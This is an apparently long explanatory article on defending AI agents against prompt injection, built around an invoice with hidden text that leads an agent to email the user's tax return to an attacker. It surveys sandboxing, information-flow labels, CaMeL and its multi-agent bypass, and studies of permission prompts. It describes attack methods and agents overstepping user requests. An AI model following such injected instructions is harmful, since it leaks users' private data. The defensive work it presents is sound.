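The invoice attack shows the value and the limit of a sandbox. Suppose Alice runs the agent and its two MCP servers under the agent's account, which can reach the internet only through her email provider. The model reads the white text on the invoice and follows its instructions. The result depends on which files she has shared with the agent's account.

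| What the agent tries to do | Alice shared only her invoices | Alice also shared her tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the tax return | Refused | Allowed |
| Connect to the email provider | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email the tax return to the attacker | Impossible, because it has no copy | Allowed |

If she shared only her invoices, the sandbox keeps the agent from reading her tax return, however clever the attacker's instructions are. Because he fooled the model, the agent could still send him the other invoices.

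Suppose Alice asked the agent to help with this year's tax return and gave it last year's as a guide. The file permissions let the agent read the old return because she shared it. The network rules let it connect to her email provider, but they can't filter emails by recipient because the address is inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic writes in its guide to isolating Claude Code that any set-up that allows outgoing traffic "can still leak data the agent can read."

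Alice could turn off email while the agent works on her taxes, but she may want it to send the old return to her accountant when it has finished. The operating system can't distinguish that email from the theft, because in both cases the same account opens the same file and connects to the same provider. Neither the agent's account nor its sandbox records whether the request came from Alice or from the invoice's author.

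## Tracking where each piece of content came from

Unlike the operating system, the agent's own program can track which texts the model has read and where they came from. It could label each piece of content on arrival with who may see it and who could have written it, then check the labels before running a tool. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning published a theory of it in 1976. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) is one of several recent papers that apply it to AI agents.

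Labels are useful because ordinary code checks them, and persuasive wording in a document doesn't affect that code. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises designers to assume that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker. Labels let the program reduce what the agent can do once it has read untrusted text.

### Readers and writers

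*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at Microsoft, in which each item has two labels. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the item, and the integrity label lists the people who could have written or changed it. Simpler systems replace the lists with single words, such as "secret" or "public" for confidentiality and "trusted" or "untrusted" for integrity.

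When the agent derives something new from several items, only people who may read all of them may read the result. Anyone who could have written any of them could have influenced it. If *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x* and *W*(*x*) the set of possible writers, then for a result *y* derived from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

*R*(*y*) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ)

*W*(*y*) = *W*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *W*(*x*ₙ)

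The program can't tell which parts of its context a model used, so Costa and colleagues give each output the combined label of everything in the context. Two rules then decide whether a tool call may go ahead:

- **Reader rule:** the agent may send *y* to a group of people *S* only if *S* ⊆ *R*(*y*).
- **Writer rule:** the agent may take an action with consequences only if *W*(*y*) ⊆ *T*, where *T* is the set of people who may direct the agent. Here that is just Alice.

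In the invoice attack, the labels change as follows.

| Step | Readers of the new item | Writers of the new item | Readers of the context | Writers of the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice asks for a summary | Anyone | Alice | Anyone | Alice |
| 2. The agent reads the invoice | Alice, sender | Sender | Alice, sender | Alice, sender |
| 3. The agent reads the tax return | Alice, accountant | Alice | Alice | Alice, sender |

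The model now tries to email the return to `records@attacker.com`. The call fails the reader rule because only Alice may read what is in the context. It also fails the writer rule because the invoice's sender could have influenced the call. Both rules apply even if nobody recognises the white text as an attack.

On another day, Alice asks the agent to send the same return to her accountant. The agent hasn't read the invoice, so the context's readers are Alice and the accountant, and its only writer is Alice. The email passes both rules.

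The reader rule alone wouldn't prevent the invoice from causing the agent to delete Alice's files, since deleting a file sends nothing to anyone. The writer rule alone would still let the agent send out private data, but only when nobody except Alice could have influenced the decision. In that case, Costa and colleagues think it fair to assume that she intended the disclosure.

The labels don't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent reads the return and then opens one of two web pages, depending on Alice's income. The owner of those pages learns something about her income even though the agent sends no text from the return. To prevent this, a program would have to block nearly all outside communication once the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

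### When everything ends up restricted

Labels can also block work that Alice wants done. If she asks about the invoice and then, in the same conversation, tells the agent to send her tax return to the accountant, the email fails both rules because the accountant isn't allowed to read the invoice and the invoice's sender could have influenced the tool call. As a conversation continues, it collects more labels, so the agent can do less.

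Starting a new conversation for each task helps, but a single task may mix trusted and untrusted content. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent that keeps restricted content out of the main model's context. It adapts Simon Willison's 2023 idea of using two models, which is also the basis for the CaMeL system. Suppose Alice asks the agent to summarize the invoice and send the summary to Bob, who is allowed to read the invoice.

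1. The main model calls the tool that reads the file. The program stores the text under a name, such as `#invoice`, and shows the model only the name.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise `#invoice`. The program stores the answer as `#summary`.
3. The main model calls the email tool with Bob's address and `#summary`. The program inserts the text and sends the message.

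The white text may corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient, because the model that chose Bob never read that text. The email tool's policy can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

This works when Alice's request determines which tools to use, but not when the agent has to read something to find out what to do, as with the calendar event that Claude was asked to "take care of". For some of these cases, FIDES lets the second model return an answer of a restricted type. A yes or no to "Is this invoice overdue?" carries a single bit, so a policy may let the main model act on it. An attacker could make the answer wrong but couldn't use it to supply an email address.

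On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and attacks, FIDES with suitable policies stopped every injection. With the policies on, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Hiding content therefore let the agent complete some tasks that the labels would otherwise have blocked. With the policies off, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%, and attacks succeeded again.

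### How an agent carries data between websites

Browsers already keep a label of this kind, the origin. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues investigated whether it still protects people who let an agent browse for them. Suppose Alice's agent checks a payment on her bank's website and then replies to a post on Reddit. Her bank details are still in the agent's context, where the browser's same-origin policy doesn't apply. Someone can write a Reddit comment telling the agent to include those details in its reply. The browser won't block this, because no script reads the bank's page.

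Their benchmark, SOPBench, pairs each of ten kinds of private page, including banking, email and pharmacy pages, with each of five kinds of page where data could leak: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. A language model generated most of the 50 pairs' pages, so no real person's data was at risk. In each run, the agent did a harmless task on the private page, then another on a page where an attacker had planted instructions. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so partial leaks didn't count.

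They tested five agentic browsers using six models in total. VisualWebArena and SeeAct are older research systems, BrowserOS is open source, and Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are commercial products. The table shows how often data leaked to X, averaged over the ten kinds of private page. In the optimised attacks, another model rewrote the instructions after each failure.

| Browser | Model | Handwritten attack | Optimised attack |
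|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | GPT-5.4 | 95% | 97% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-5.4 | 61% | 86% |
| BrowserOS | GPT-5.4 | 54% | 69% |
| Comet | GPT-5.4 | 70% | Not tested |
| Comet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | Not tested |
| Comet | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT Atlas | GPT-5.5 | 63% | Not tested |

The figures for the commercial browsers are rough because the researchers had to operate those browsers by hand and ran each pair only three times, compared with 100 times for the others. Newer models that resist injection better would probably leak less. Leak rates also depended on the destination. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked to Reddit in 20% of runs under the handwritten attack, but leaked to Google Forms every time for nine of the ten kinds of private page. This may be because a form exists to collect information and its owner controls the whole page.

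Data also leaked without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page in a text box, it copied the frame's contents into the box every time. Some users might have wanted that. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited two separate pages and neither contained an attack.

### SOPGuard's labels

Wang and colleagues then added labels to BrowserOS. Their system, SOPGuard, works like this:

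1. When the agent reads a page, the program stores the text with the page's origin.
2. When the model produces something new, such as a summary, the program asks it which stored items it used. The summary gets the origins of all those items.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, the program compares the text's origins with the page's.
4. If any of them differ, the browser pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

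With SOPGuard, the violation rate on the benchmark fell to 0.00. Tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer, and the agent completed about as many as before. A rate of zero means the browser prompted the user whenever it should have. It doesn't measure whether users make good decisions when prompted, because a transfer the user approves no longer counts as a violation.

SOPGuard avoids much of the label spread in basic information-flow control because it doesn't give each output every label in the context. But it relies on the model to report what it used, and an attacker can try to influence that report. Without an attack, the lists of origins from GPT-5.4 and o3 had an average overlap of at least 0.955 with lists made by people, where 1 is a perfect match. Attacks aimed at the labelling step raised the violation rate only slightly. The attacker had to get the agent to both leak the data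 and mislabel its source, and text copied word for word already had a label. SOPGuard's labels are therefore useful evidence, but they don't give the firm guarantee that FIDES gets by assuming that the model may have used everything.

The checks also apply to tools that type into pages. In the attack on Comet that stole local files, the agent put the data in a web address and opened that address, so a complete defence would also have to check web addresses.

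An alternative to tracking data is to detect the injected instructions themselves, but none of the five detection programs Wang and colleagues tested had both a low miss rate and a low false-alarm rate. One, WebSentinel, missed almost no attacks but flagged 6% to 44% of clean pages, depending on the site.

### A hostile comment has its host's origin

SOPGuard stops data from moving between sites, but an attack may not need to move any. Suppose Alice's agent reads a GitHub comment containing an instruction to delete one of her projects there. The comment and the delete button have the same origin, whoever wrote the comment, so an origin check would not flag the deletion.

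Chrome's agent has a similar gap. Google announced a protection called Agent Origin Sets in December 2025. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as limiting the agent's access to sites relevant to the user's task. The model doesn't see frames from unrelated origins, and a separate model that doesn't read web content vets each action. Iqbal (October 2026) describes the same rule about frames and points out that if an advertiser's script writes text directly into a shop's page, the text has the shop's origin and the agent sees it.

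*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, August 2026) reports the same limit in WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets pages offer tools to an agent. For example, a shop's page might offer a checkout tool. But an advertising script on that page runs under the shop's origin, so it can also register tools and replace or remove the shop's tools.

Their defence gives each script an unforgeable credential for the tools it registers, much like the capabilities that Norm Hardy preferred. A script can't replace or remove a tool without the right credential, and this reduced successful attacks of that kind from 20 in 20 attempts to none. The credential proves that a script registered a tool, but not that the shop trusts the script. Every script that registers a tool gets a credential, including the attacker's, so a label based on credentials marks the attacker's tools as legitimate too.

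| Defence | Successful attacks through a tool's description | Successful attacks through a tool's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels alone | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| A second model reads the text first | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

Labels alone made almost no difference. A label assigned when a script registers a tool also can't reflect the text the tool returns later. The second model did much better, but an attacker who knew its instructions got 15 of 16 attacks past it, usually after one rewrite, by putting the malicious instruction in the tool's name. Lee and colleagues conclude that browsers need to identify individual scripts and that sites need to declare which ones they trust.

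### Dividing a page by who wrote it

INTACT, the system Iqbal's paper proposes, identifies which script wrote each part of a page. As the page loads, the browser records every script that creates or changes an element, such as a paragraph, link or text field. INTACT also records what each element can do.

INTACT then has the model pick the part of the page that seems relevant to the task, which saves time. It shows the model the elements in that part one at a time, along with the user's request and a list of the actions chosen so far, but without any other element's text. If a paragraph contains an instruction to click "Buy now", the model can only choose an action for that paragraph, which has nothing to click. The program asks the user before it acts on any element that an outside party created or changed.

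Iqbal tested this on copies of 1,091 real pages, with a model told to follow any injected instruction. The attacks got past INTACT's planner 12.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the planner that read whole pages. Those that got past INTACT's planner led at most to a request for the user's consent, and almost all of them told the agent to use the attacker's own field or button. Attacks that pointed to somebody else's button hardly ever worked. The agent never copied data from elsewhere on the page into an attacker's field, even when asked to, because it couldn't see the data.

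INTACT wouldn't have asked the user for anything on 979 of the 1,091 harmless tasks, and about half of the other tasks involved cookie banners. But planning took a median of 83 seconds, against 2.5 for the ordinary planner, because INTACT called the model about 55 times per task. Iqbal estimates that running the calls in parallel would cut this to 12.5 seconds. The agent also can't compare two prices on a page if it sees them one at a time. A model acting as judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, against 4.9% of the ordinary planner's. On 3.7% of tasks, it rated only the ordinary planner's plan suitable.

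INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server and scripts deliver, so a hostile comment that Reddit serves as part of its page would apparently count as Reddit's own content. The comment still couldn't make the agent click another element, but the agent might follow a link inside the comment without asking Alice.

Untrusted Content Masking, which Nikolić and colleagues published in July 2026, treats text as untrusted if the site's owner can't vouch for it, even when the owner's server delivers it. The owner marks the parts of the page that hold this text, such as reviews and comments, and the agent receives a placeholder for each one. To find out whether a review is positive, the agent can query a second model, which can return only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list.

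In a test with twelve attacks on a copy of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, 17% succeeded against an undefended agent, 8% against one with a warning in its instructions, and none against one with masking. Across ten purpose-built websites, the agent completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Some questions on GitLab needed a free-text answer, such as a contributor's name, so the researchers let the second model supply it if the user approved the text first.

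Masking protects the agent's plan better than it protects the facts the agent acts on. Suppose Alice asks the agent to invite Marko to her project "dotfiles". The project names are hidden, so the agent asks the second model whether each one is "dotfiles". An attacker's project could have a name that tricks the model into answering yes, and the agent would invite Marko to the wrong project. Restricting the model's answers to certain types doesn't prevent this, because a wrong yes is still a valid yes-or-no answer.

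### If the site is dishonest or forgets a label

INTACT and Untrusted Content Masking both assume that the site itself is honest. Nikolić and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that half of internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations that would hurt themselves by attacking their visitors. They suggest keeping a list of trusted sites and using less certain defences everywhere else. But the assumption fails when criminals break into a respectable site, as they did in the Download.Ject attack of 2004, or when an agent is asked to summarise a site the attacker owns, such as attacker.example.

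A program can instead treat an entire unfamiliar page as untrusted. The agent can still summarise it for Alice, since showing her text has few consequences, but it can't then send emails or run commands in the same context. The assumption of honesty matters most when the agent has to act on the site, such as to buy something.

Honest owners also make mistakes. When the researchers left one hostile GitLab description unmarked, attacks succeeded 6% of the time, close to the 8% for an agent with only a warning. They estimate that owners would need only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark all the untrusted parts of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. If an owner marks nothing, a language model can guess the rules from a page's structure, with the text removed so that it can't mislead the model. This method missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but it missed about 6% on Booking.com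 and 8.5% on GitLab. Because a single missed label can let attacks through, those rates are too high to guarantee protection.

### Who labels the invoice?

A PDF on Alice's laptop has no site owner to label it, so if her agent used FIDES, the developer of the tool that reads the file would have to label it. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. According to its documentation, FIDES is still experimental and available only for Python, with a .NET version to follow.

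Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains the labels with an agent that sorts GitHub bug reports. A hostile report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment.

1. The tool that fetches the report labels it untrusted and public.
2. The model falls for the instruction and reads the secrets file, which the file tool labels trusted and private. The context is now untrusted and private.
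3. The model tries to post the comment. The posting tool accepts only public content, so the program blocks the call or asks a person to approve it.

In this example, the file tool labels what it reads as trusted. That may be reasonable for a software project whose maintainers decide what goes into it. But if the developer of Alice's file server did the same, the invoice's white text would be labeled trusted because it was on her disk, which is the assumption the system was designed to replace.

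The label depends on who supplies it and what they know.

| Who supplies the label | What they base it on | Label on the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system | The account that owns the file | Alice's |
| The browser or mail program | Where the file came from | From the internet, if the Mark of the Web survives |
| The email tool's developer | Strangers can send Alice email | Untrusted |
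| A file tool's developer who copies Microsoft's example | The project's maintainers control its files | Trusted |

The email tool's developer has the best information about where the invoice came from, but the agent in the attack reads the invoice from the disk through the file tool. The label is lost unless the email tool saves it with the file and the file tool checks for it.

Developers may also forget to label a tool's output. According to the May announcement, FIDES would treat unlabeled output as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation now lists the default as untrusted and public. That is safer for an invoice, but an unlabeled tax return would still count as public. A default of untrusted and private would protect against both mistakes but block more legitimate work.

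Even the label "private" is too coarse for Alice's email. The released version has three levels of confidentiality (public, private and a higher level for personal identity and passwords), whereas the design in the research paper allowed a list of readers. The same tool sends email to Alice's accountant and to the attacker. If that tool accepts private content, the confidentiality check allows both emails, and if it accepts only public content, the check blocks both. The developer could add a separate check of the recipient. Without one, only the invoice's "untrusted" label would distinguish the theft from the email Alice wants, so the theft would go through if a file tool labeled the invoice trusted.

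The safest choice for Alice's file server is to label a file untrusted unless there is good evidence that she wrote it. The invoice would then be labeled untrusted, but so would many of her own documents, since a missing Mark of the Web is only weak evidence that she wrote them. Her notes are harder to label because they contain both her own instructions and an article she pasted in. Labeling the whole file untrusted would stop the agent from acting on her instructions, while labeling it trusted would let the agent act on the article. A text editor could label each paragraph when she pastes it, but plain text files, which many people use for notes, have nowhere to store the labels.

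Suppose every label is right. Alice reads the invoice, finds it genuine and tells the agent to pay it. The payment details come from the invoice, so the payment fails the writer rule just as the theft did. The program could ask her to confirm, but then she has to check the details herself. The label correctly records that the sender influenced the call, but only Alice's request shows that she wants him to.

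## Limiting the agent to what the user's request needs

A program could use Alice's request to set the agent's permissions in advance. If she asks for a summary of an invoice, the agent may read that file and do nothing else. If she asks it to pay the invoice, it may also make one payment. Her login can't set these limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take.

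The program has to set the agent's permissions before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written, and nothing the agent reads later may widen them. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes permissions that apply to one task and that later information can narrow but not widen.

### Planning before reading

The best-known system built this way is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

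1. A planning model receives Alice's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no files, emails or web pages. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, to carry out the request.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores what they return in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs something from a text, such as a date or a summary, the interpreter passes the text to a second model without tools, as in FIDES, and stores the answer in another variable.
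4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that looks at the tool, the values and their sources, and allows or denies the call.

For "Summarise invoice.pdf", the program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this invoice", invoice)
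show_user(summary)
```

The white text can still spoil the summary, but the program has no line that opens the tax return or sends an email, and the stranger can't add one.

The policies are needed because a program can run exactly as written and still use a bad value. Suppose Alice asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him her notes. Someone in the chat has written that Bob's new address is `records@attacker.com`. The program looks up the address and sends the notes to the attacker, unless a policy blocks recipients whose address came from the chat.

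A program can also contain branches, such as "pay the invoice if it's overdue, otherwise remind me on Friday". The invoice's author can influence which branch runs but can't add a new one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a breach of the plan.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*Trident* (2026), a paper on a later system, includes a fresh test of CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark.

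| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 34.1% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 42.3% | 0.0% |
| Undefended | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.4% | 0.0% |

With GPT-4.1, CaMeL stopped every attack but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. With Sonnet 4.5, it reduced task completion by about as much but had no measurable security benefit, because the model already resisted every attack in the benchmark. That resistance is due more to the age of the attacks than to the model, since a newer set in the same paper succeeded against undefended Sonnet 4.5 in 12.9% of runs.

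CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, and found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to add each tool's exact output format to its description, because the planning model writes code for data it hasn't seen.

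They also found a way around CaMeL when several agents work together. In their demonstration, one agent took the user's request, another read a database of job applicants and a third sent messages. CaMeL protected all three. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but a hostile database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent's program pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that also sent the email.

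Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates programs through a screen, because the planning model has to anticipate whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such plans needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as AgentDojo's, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that didn't run. The extra branches give an attacker more options, since fake content on the screen could steer the agent into whichever one suits the attacker.

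### Simpler rules for developers and users

CaMeL is the most elaborate of the six designs that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends to developers. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How the agent works | What a hostile document can still change |
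|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Turns the request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | None of the agent's choices |
| Plan-then-execute | Lists its actions before reading anything | The contents of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | Has a separate model check each document and return a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | Plans with one model and reads with another, which has no tools | The text the reading model returns |
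| Code-then-execute | Writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Values in the program and the branch it takes |
| Context-minimisation | Removes the user's prompt from the context before replying | Not the main concern, since this targets hostile text in the prompt |

In their map-reduce example, an agent is asked to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. The agent has a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file onto the list, but could also have got a file onto it by sending a real invoice.

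These patterns are for people who build agents. Alice installs an agent and adds tools to it, so she needs a test she can apply herself. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes one. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Alice's agent had all three when it read the invoice. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

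Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is similar but broader. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. The two rules differ on an agent that can do damage without stealing anything.

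| What the agent can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Read strangers' emails, read Alice's files and send email | Danger of theft | Needs supervision |
| Read strangers' emails and delete Alice's files, but send nothing out | No danger of theft | Needs supervision |
| Read web pages and post from Alice's public account, with no private data | No danger of theft | Depends on whether the account is "sensitive" |

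In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the wider scope but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if a stranger's text can make it change things. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that B covers any system that matters to the user, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading of B answers the objection, but it leaves the developer to decide which systems matter, and a public account with nothing secret in it is easy to overlook.

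Both rules are easy to apply, and they don't depend on what Alice has asked for. An assistant that answers her email needs all three properties every day, whether she asks for one reply or a hundred.

### "Pay what this invoice says"

Suppose Alice tells the agent to pay the invoice. CaMeL's planning model can still write the program in advance:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
details = ask_reader("Find the account number and amount", invoice)
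pay(details.account, details.amount)
```

Alice's request limits the program to one payment, so the white text can't make it send an email or make a second payment. But the request doesn't set the account or the amount, so whoever wrote the invoice chooses both. If the white text gives new bank details, the second model may return those, and the program would then pay the attacker.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false data without changing the agent's plan. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 40.7% against one that fixed its plan in advance. CaMeL with its policies turned on reduced the success rate to 23.1%, but it was much less effective here than against injected instructions, nearly all of which it has blocked.

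A policy could refuse any payment whose account or amount came from an untrusted source. Nikolaou and colleagues use this rule as an example in CaMeLoT, which checks every path through a CaMeL program before the interpreter runs it. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of the problem and rewrites the program. Checking first avoids discovering the conflict halfway through a long task. But if the account number appears only on the invoice, no rewritten program can satisfy the rule, and the agent can't pay Alice's supplier.

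Trident gets the account number from somewhere else. In its example, a manager forwards a caterer's email to an employee and asks the employee to handle whatever the caterer requests and pay from the team's account.

1. The company's administrator has already written a rule template. It allows a payment of up to $5,000 to an account taken from the record of an approved vendor. There are three such vendors.
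2. Before anyone opens the email, a policy model reads the employee's request and selects the template, limited to one use.
3. A reading model with no permissions looks at the email and reports which of the three vendors sent the invoice.
4. The planning model looks up that vendor, and ordinary code copies the account number from the company's record into the rule.
5. The amount comes from the invoice. The planning model never sees it, and the code checks only that it is under the limit.

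An attacker who adds "our bank details have changed" to an email can't redirect the payment to his own account, because the rule doesn't accept an account number from an email. He could still send the payment to another approved vendor or raise the amount to as much as $5,000. If the user's request includes a lower maximum, the policy model can lower the limit to match.

Alice's list of saved payees could serve the same purpose as the vendor records. It wouldn't help with a supplier she has never paid, so she would have to confirm that supplier's account number some other way, perhaps by phone.

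Trident also measures how much the email can influence the plan. A yes or no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among three vendors counts as log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the administrator allows β bits of answers and σ bits of feedback about what succeeded or failed, an attacker can bring about at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action. The researchers proved this bound and checked the proof by computer, but it is loose in practice. In their tests of tasks that depend on outside content, a typical run used at least 19 bits of answers and 5 of feedback, enough for 2²⁴, or about 17 million, courses of action. An attacker can do harm with just one bit if the rules permit the harmful option. The researchers set the limits too high to matter in those tests, so the results that follow are due to the hidden text, the rules and the user's approvals.

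### How the newer systems compare

Those tests used ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks that came with Trident. Every task requires the agent to read untrusted content, and in 43 of them that content determines part of the plan. The figures below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Trident avoided the newest models because they already resist many of these attacks, which would have hidden the effect of the defences.

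| System | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed if the user approves everything | Attacks that succeed if the user rejects every request that shows one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.9% | 12.9% | It never asks |
| CaMeL | 8.8% | 0.0% | It never asks |
| Progent | 55.7% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 3.3% | 0.0% | It never asks |
| FIDES, with approvals | 75.2% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
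| Trident | 64.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

In Progent, a model writes permission rules from the user's request and revises them as tool results arrive. This lets the rules adapt, but a hostile document can influence the revision, which is why some attacks got through without the user seeing them. This is good evidence for setting permissions before the agent reads any tool results.

Once users could approve exceptions, FIDES completed more tasks than Trident, except with GPT-4.1, where Trident completed 54.2% and FIDES 36.6%. But FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover calls that users approve, whereas Trident still blocks anything that breaks the administrator's rules. Trident costs $0.10 to $0.24 a run, compared with less than $0.05 for an undefended agent.

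*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids some of the lost work by postponing decisions. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and holds back changes whose safety is unclear while the agent keeps working. In the paper's example, a guide on the web leads the agent to add a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the project. Many legitimate projects have such scripts, so the system lets the agent add it to a temporary copy. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, the system blocks the transfer and discards the script.

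On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, slightly more than without protection. When Kairos refused every doubtful change instead, the agent completed only 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. By default, a language model makes the postponed decisions by comparing each change with the user's task. Because it reads untrusted content to do so, an attacker can try to fool it too. Kairos also can't postpone a decision when the agent needs a real reply to continue.

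### Do people read permission prompts?

Most of these designs leave the hardest decisions to the user. Trident's tests cover two extremes, a user who approves everything and one who catches every attack. According to the evidence, real people are uncomfortably close to the first.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

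Anthropic published this to explain why an automatic check would replace most prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Alice would. The drop during long sessions is harder to dismiss. The automatic check is a classifier that blocks dangerous actions and compares what the agent does with what the user wants. It stopped 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

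Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who approved each action blocked about 60% of those seven, while people who had first written standing rules blocked about 40%.

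The rule-writers mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Nothing real was at stake, and some of these actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. Even so, every prompt described the action in plain language, and many people approved actions they hadn't requested.

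Prompts can still be useful because people do stop for some of them, so their design and frequency matter. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, but only a third of Firefox's certificate warnings and a tenth of its malware and phishing warnings. Claude Code's users likewise rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

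### What Alice needs to see

A blanket prompt for the invoice theft might be "Allow the agent to send email?" Alice would probably agree, since she uses it for email all the time. A specific prompt would look more like this:

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise invoice.pdf, which a stranger wrote, and the agent then tries to send tax-return-2025.pdf to records@attacker.com, an address it found in the invoice. The agent should ask the user to confirm before it sends the file. The confirmation prompt should show the file name, the recipient, where the address came from and the user's original request, and warn that sending can't be undone.

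The first line names the recipients and the attachment, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) advises. The middle lines let Alice compare the action with her request, and here the two clearly don't match. The last line shows whether she can recover from the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests.

Many current approval prompts show the user little about what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the action went through on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it doesn't show what the script does.

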